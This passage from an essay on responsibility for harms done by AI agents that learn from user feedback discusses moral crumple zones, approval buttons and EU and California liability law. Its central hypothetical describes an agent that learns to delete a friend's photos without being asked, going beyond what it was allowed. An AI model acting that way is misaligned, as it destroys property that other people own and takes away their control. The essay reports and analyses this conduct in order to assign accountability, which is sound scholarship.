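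Another case is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the safety features Volvo had built into the car, which would probably have stopped it in time, were switched off while Uber's software was driving. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the police might seek charges against the safety driver, whose job was to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. Prosecutors later decided not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

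The driver was looking down before the crash and may have been watching a programme on her phone, so she was partly to blame. Elish accepts that operators' actions contributed to accidents like these, but argues that people focus on the operators and overlook the designers, managers and regulators who also had control. A designer who relies on someone to sit idle for hours and then react within seconds is ignoring decades of research on how badly people do this.

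Elish chose these cases to illustrate an idea, so they don't show how often it applies. One of them, the Therac-25, is a counterexample. In the 1980s, this radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had not delivered the dose. Reporters blamed the computer rather than the technicians, who had no way of seeing the fault. By the time the public heard about the accidents, investigators had already traced them to the manufacturer.

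An approval button makes it easier to blame the user because it leaves a record that she agreed. Elish describes a 2015 proposal by Tesla under which the driver would have to "sign off" on each lane change by clicking the turn signal. Alice's tap serves the same purpose. The log shows that she approved a deletion at 2.02 pm, but not that it was the 39th request that afternoon or that she had to open a separate page to see which files it covered. Anthropic's testers approved most of the plainly dangerous commands they saw, so a designer has good reason to expect careless taps. A company that relies on them anyway does little to protect the pictures, but it can answer complaints by pointing to the user's approval.

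Elish notes that people who believe an accident was their own fault may not use their legal rights. So if Alice remembers pressing the button, she may never ask the company to put things right.

### Approving, teaching and benefiting

People who hold Alice responsible could mean that she approved the deletion, that her feedback taught the agent to do it, or that she benefited from it. The album case shows that one of these claims can be true without the others.

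| What happened | Did she approve it? | Did she teach it? | Did she benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent listed the files, including Ben's, and she said yes once | Yes | Hardly | Yes |
| She approved forty deletions of sunsets, and the agent then deleted Ben's pictures unasked | No | Yes | Yes |
| She installed the agent yesterday, and other users' approvals had taught it to delete unasked | No | No | Yes |

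The strongest reason to blame Alice is that she approved this particular deletion and could have stopped it. But her approval counts only for what she had a fair chance to see. If the request showed Ben's name beside the twelve pictures, she knew enough to refuse, and he can reasonably resent her for saying yes. If it read "Remove 312 duplicates?", she agreed to a description that wasn't true of his pictures. Either way, she could not give permission on Ben's behalf, so her approval doesn't reduce the company's responsibility to him, even if it makes her responsible too.

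Alice helped to cause the deletion by teaching the agent, but the company also helped to cause it, by treating approvals as lessons and letting the agent generalise from her sunsets to pictures that somebody else had added. Alice was answering a question about sunsets. A customer who praises a waiter for being quick isn't to blame if the waiter later runs and spills soup on someone. Alice would share the blame only if she knew, or should have known, that her answers were setting a policy.

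When other users taught the agent, Alice contributed nothing, and each of them contributed very little. If 200,000 people gave forty approvals each, any one person's approvals were one part in 200,000 of what the agent learned, and removing them would almost certainly have changed nothing. Most of these people approved deletions they wanted. The company collected all the approvals, and only it could study their combined effect.

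Alice benefited in all three cases, so benefit cannot explain why she deserves more blame in one than in another. People can also benefit from wrongs they know nothing about. Her benefit is a better reason to ask her to share the cost, on the principle that those who gain from a risky activity should pay for the harm it does. The company probably owes more than she does, because she gained some storage space and perhaps saved an hour, while it gained a product it could improve with every user's answers. Vallor and Bekey similarly ask whether Tesla should compensate the public for the risk of letting its cars learn on public roads, since it profits if they improve.

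### When blaming the user would be fair

Alice deserves blame for what she taught the agent only if she knew that her approvals would change its later behaviour, and roughly how. She couldn't learn either from a notice that the company uses feedback "to improve our services", or see from it that approving the deletion of a sunset photo might lead to Ben losing his pictures.

She must also have had some control over what the agent learned. This is difficult because, as Matthias explains, people can only infer what a neural network has stored by observing how it behaves. So the company would have to give her control outside the model, for example with a page that lists everything the agent may now do without asking and lets her remove items.

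Finally, Alice needs fair warning. Matthias concedes that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling its lifts without properly advertising their dangers. But giving a warning doesn't necessarily pass the responsibility to the user. If the agent's instructions say that it "may occasionally delete files unexpectedly", all Alice can do is stop using it. It would be more useful for the agent to propose a standing rule after her fortieth approval, and to tell her that the rule would also cover pictures other people have added. If she accepted, she would answer for the rule much as she would for a deletion she had approved.

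Users can be at fault without such a notice. Alice gave the agent access to an album that she knew contained her friends' pictures, and she was better placed than the company to know whose they were. If she had seen it delete one of Chloe's pictures without asking the week before and let it carry on, she knew enough to stop it. A user who approves everything just to stop the agent from bothering her also has little excuse. Always excusing users would treat them as incompetent. It would also be worse for Ben, since Alice is the only person involved who knows him.

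Even if Alice is blameless, she owes it to Ben to tell him what happened, take away the agent's access and help him look for copies. People whose dog breaks a neighbour's vase apologise and offer to help, even if the dog has never misbehaved before.

Alice's carelessness doesn't make the company any less to blame for its own failings, because blame isn't a fixed amount to be divided between them. The law must still determine who pays how much of the compensation, which does have a fixed total.

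### Product liability in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) will make companies pay for many harms of this kind without proof that they were careless. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December.) It covers software, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Anyone who suffers the relevant kind of damage from a defective product can claim, even if, like Ben, they never bought or used it.

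A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. A court deciding this must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. In the recitals, which explain the purpose of the articles, the European Union adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". Matthias thought the lift's ability to learn excused its manufacturer, whereas here such an ability is part of the case for liability.

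A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it placed the product on the market. It loses this defence if the defect is due to software within its control, and a product stays within its control as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. Many agents would meet this condition.

Companies can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available. Izquierdo Grau, in *Development risks defence in the digital age*, calls this defence one of the pillars of product liability law. It could matter a great deal for learning systems, because a company might say that no test could have revealed that its agent would delete Ben's pictures. The better reply is that the defect was the agent's general tendency to stop asking, which the company could have tested for. The defence also takes into account what could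 be known while the product is under the manufacturer's control, so a company that keeps updating an agent probably has to keep up with the research. How strictly courts will apply the defence to AI agents is uncertain.

The rules on shared causes fit the variants of the album fairly well. A manufacturer cannot reduce what it pays on the grounds that a third party's act also contributed to the damage. If courts treat feedback as such an act, the company couldn't reduce Ben's compensation by pointing to approvals from Alice or other users. But if Alice claimed compensation for her own framed dinner picture, the court could reduce or refuse it if she was at fault, for example by approving a clear list without reading it.

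The law would not treat the agent as safe merely because she was careless. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, and the European Union gives the example of someone who operates machinery without concentrating. Hurried taps on an approval box seem just as foreseeable. A manufacturer also can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect, because a warning alone doesn't make an otherwise defective product safe.

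The Directive also makes it easier for Ben to prove his claim. He would have to show that the agent was defective and that the defect caused his loss, but he has no access to the company's training records. Once he has shown that his claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company doesn't comply. If technical complexity still makes the proof excessively difficult, he may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

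Compensation is limited mainly by the kind of harm. It covers the destruction of private files, including the cost of restoring them, but someone who can restore them from a backup for free may have no material loss to claim. Holiday pictures have little market value, and compensation for distress depends on national law. Files used even partly for work aren't covered, which would exclude the event photographs that Alice's employer makes her sort.

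A breach of privacy doesn't by itself create liability under the Directive. If the agent published the picture of Ben in hospital, Ben would have to rely on data protection or other law, unless the publication caused him a medically recognised psychological injury. He could therefore have a claim under the Directive for a lost beach picture but not for the exposure of his illness, which most people would consider worse.

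An agent on the market before December 2026 could still come under the new rules. Under the Directive's recitals, when continuous learning substantially modifies an AI system, the system counts as newly available from that moment. By the fallback definition, a substantial modification must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee in its first risk assessment, and must also create a new hazard or increase an existing one. An agent that unexpectedly learned to delete files without being asked might meet this definition.

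### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on them too much. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties could protect employees from becoming moral crumple zones, people who are blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. An employer that gave one clerk 500 decisions an hour to approve would struggle to show that it had complied.

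Neither duty applies yet. The law firm White & Case explains in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed most of the obligations in the chapter on high-risk systems. The law firm Cuatrecasas gives the new dates in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The obligations will apply to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to systems built into regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

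The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation, attributes the delay to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities. It also weakens a training duty on companies, which previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough and now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

Alice's album would fall outside these rules even after 2027. Tidying holiday pictures isn't a high-risk use, and the Act doesn't treat people who use AI for private purposes as deployers. The rules would cover an agent that sorted job applications for her employer.

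The same regulation sensibly divides responsibility between makers and users in its ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people who haven't consented. The ban takes effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. A provider breaks the ban if it intends its system for this purpose, or if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and it has no reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for that purpose, so producing such an image by accident doesn't break the ban.

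It would make sense to divide responsibility for the album in a similar way. Alice would answer for setting out to remove Ben's pictures, and the company would answer for letting its agent gradually start deleting them when the company could have foreseen and prevented this.

### "The AI did it"

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents defendants from turning Matthias's argument into a defence. People or companies that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend themselves by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether they caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and whether somebody else was at fault, so the law doesn't make them automatically liable. As a user, Alice couldn't simply blame the agent either.

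A Canadian tribunal rejected a similar argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to pay him the difference. The case concerned wrong information on a company's own website, so it doesn't settle who answers for habits an agent has learned from its users.

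Companies can also try to assign responsibility by contract. If the agent's terms of service made Alice responsible for everything it does, this might affect what she and the company owe each other, within the limits of consumer law. But Ben never agreed to the terms, so they cannot take away his claims. Nor would they defeat Alice's claim for her dinner picture, because Article 15 of the EU Directive prevents a contract from limiting a manufacturer's liability to an injured person. The terms could matter more for harm that the Directive doesn't cover, such as a breach of privacy, where the result would depend on other laws.

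Such terms have little bearing on whether Alice deserves blame. She probably accepted them unread and had no power to negotiate, so her acceptance would fail several of Singh's criteria for valid consent. She also could not use the clause to find out what the agent had learned from her approvals, or to stop it from deleting Ben's pictures.
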